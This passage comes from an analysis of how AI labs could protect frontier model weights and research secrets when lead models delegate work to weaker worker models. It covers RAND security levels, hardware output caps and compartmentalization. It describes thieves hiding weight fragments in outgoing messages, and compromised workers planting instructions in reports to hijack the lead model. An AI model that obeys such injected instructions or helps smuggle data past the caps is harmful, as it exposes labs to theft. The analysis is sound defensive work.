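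The highest level of protection, SL5, isn't available yet either. In 2024, RAND called it "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community. A year later, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She listed as an open question whether a company could keep running a model at all under SL5. The 2026 draft is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and according to a staff profile published by the research program MATS, the group is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading laboratories. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has proposed a national effort to reach that level.

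These delays are a better argument for the arrangement than floor space is. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add hardened buildings and secure hardware at short notice. A laboratory that needs strong protection soon may be able to prepare one small building well before it could protect a whole fleet. During that period, the threshold would be real, and weaker models would let research continue at a reasonable speed while the frontier model ran on the few protected machines.

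### Traffic between the lead and its workers

Leads and workers exchange messages across the boundary around the weights all day. A thief who has taken over a machine inside that boundary could try to hide pieces of the weights in the outgoing text. This is hard because the messages are tiny compared with the weights. Gu and Lin's leads wrote briefs that averaged 45 to 130 words, or roughly 240 to 700 bytes. RAND puts frontier weights in the terabytes, and one terabyte is equivalent to more than a billion of the longer briefs.

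This difference makes it possible to cap the data that can leave. Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft in progress. RAND suggests, as an example for SL4, that the data leaving a protected setup in a year should total no more than 5% of the size of the weights. At that rate, copying all the weights would take 20 years. RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their full size, because a thief could round the numbers or take only a portion. Copying that part would take at most two years.

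Thiergart and colleagues suggest nearly the same division of labor as this arrangement. A frontier model could send high-level experiment plans to "less capable models" outside the enclave, which would carry them out. They suggest this to save outgoing bandwidth, not to limit the number of copies. Because the experiments run outside, a frontier agent that does everything itself has to send every search, edit and command across the boundary, while one that only writes plans sends much less.

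It would have to send very little, though. The 42 replicas write 21.8 billion tokens a day, or about 87 gigabytes. For a one-terabyte model, RAND's limit of 5% of the model's size per year allows about 137 megabytes a day, which is 0.16% of the replicas' output. The 50 gigabytes a month that RAND would let out of an isolated SL5 network is still only about 2% of their output.

Much of what a model writes is private reasoning that can stay inside, but the rest would still exceed the cap if leads delegated as Gu and Lin's did. The 137 megabytes would cover about 200,000 briefs of 130 words a day, or fewer than seven for each of 30,000 leads. A lead that finished a task every 38 minutes would go through about 38 tasks a day. Gu and Lin's leads also wrote the code themselves, which takes far more text than a brief. Compressing the messages would help somewhat. Under a cap this strict, a laboratory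 would mostly have to hand over whole experiments instead of single searches, and let workers write the code.

The coding experiments worked best when the lead wrote the difficult code, but this sends more data out of the enclave. If the workers write it instead, outgoing data can be tightly capped, but the workers must be stronger and so need more protection themselves.

The reports that workers send back are also a risk, because a machine holding the weights has to process them. An attacker who controls a worker could put instructions in its report and try to get the lead to follow them, or exploit a flaw in the software that reads the report. RAND lists attacks of this kind, in which a prompt causes a system to run code, as specific to AI. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to screen outside data for hostile content, but they concede that no known method works reliably against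 a sophisticated attacker.

A frontier agent working alone would read even more untrusted text, since it would see the raw files and logs. Delegation reduces the volume, but the worker models could also produce hostile text, for example if an outside developer planted that behavior in a public model. The laboratory can limit the damage by accepting reports only in a fixed format and giving leads no tools inside the enclave except one for sending messages out.

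### Research secrets in the workers' hands

Output limits protect weights because weights are large, but they do almost nothing to protect research ideas. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how a company could protect the techniques and design knowledge behind its models. From 2012 to 2023, improvements of this kind halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a year's worth of them is equivalent to nearly three times as many chips. Thiergart points out that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code, which would easily fit in a 130-word brief.

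Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal such knowledge. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but ideas spread through code, documents, messages and what people remember. They mainly recommend dividing information into compartments, so that each secret is kept in fewer places and fewer people know all of it.

Delegation tends to spread research secrets. When a lead model hands an idea to six workers, the idea ends up in six histories, along with the code that implements it and the results that show whether it works. Weaker workers also need more attempts, which leave more logs. A laboratory that uses only frontier models keeps many of the same secrets in its code and experiment records, so the exposure isn't new, but delegation probably increases it.

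The bigger danger is that the laboratory guards worker machines loosely because they run a public model. A thief who broke into them would find no weights worth stealing, but could read the current research program's prompts and code. A state that already has capable models and enough chips may find these more useful than a copy of a model that will be out of date in a few months.

A company may reasonably protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it considers the weights the likelier target. Thiergart and colleagues are stricter. They count research and software among the assets to protect, and they put the whole internal network in hardened areas, including the parts outside the enclaves where experiments run. A laboratory that followed their advice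 would have to house its workers in hardened space too, which would remove much of the saving expected from the threshold argument. Thiergart and colleagues do allow lighter building rules for a company that worries only about theft of weights and keys.

Workers have one advantage for secrecy, which is that each starts with only the information in its brief. Thiergart expects that the extreme compartmentalization used in government programs would reduce human researchers' productivity prohibitively. It might reduce software agents' productivity less, since they don't need hallway conversations to do a narrow task. The laboratory could give each worker only the files its subtask requires, leave out the purpose of the experiment, and delete the worker's history once someone has accepted the result.

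That also has a drawback, because a worker that doesn't know the purpose of an experiment is less likely to notice that something important is missing from the plan, as happened in one of Liu's tasks. Some subtasks also can't be done with so little information. For example, a worker that searches old experiment logs for similar failures has to read a large part of the laboratory's history, so the laboratory should run such searches on its best-protected worker machines.

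### Spending the same effort elsewhere

Securing the common routes protects every copy at once. In the model, lowering *c* from 10% to 6.2% with all 125 replicas still running reduces the risk as much as removing 83 of them. Tighter access control is probably the first thing to try, since it addresses insiders and stolen credentials and doesn't slow the agents. Confidential computing, in which the chips keep the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware that runs only approved code, could do more. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, but Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial versions don't cover physical attacks. A small, well-guarded fleet helps against physical attacks. Experts disagreed more about output limits. Some told RAND that a company could apply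 them without much harm to legitimate work, and others said they are ineffective and very disruptive. Weaker workers are most useful for limiting output, because they reduce what the frontier model has to send out. A laboratory that has neither a strict output limit nor a hardened building to move into would probably gain more security from tightening access control and deleting stray copies than from replacing its frontier agents.
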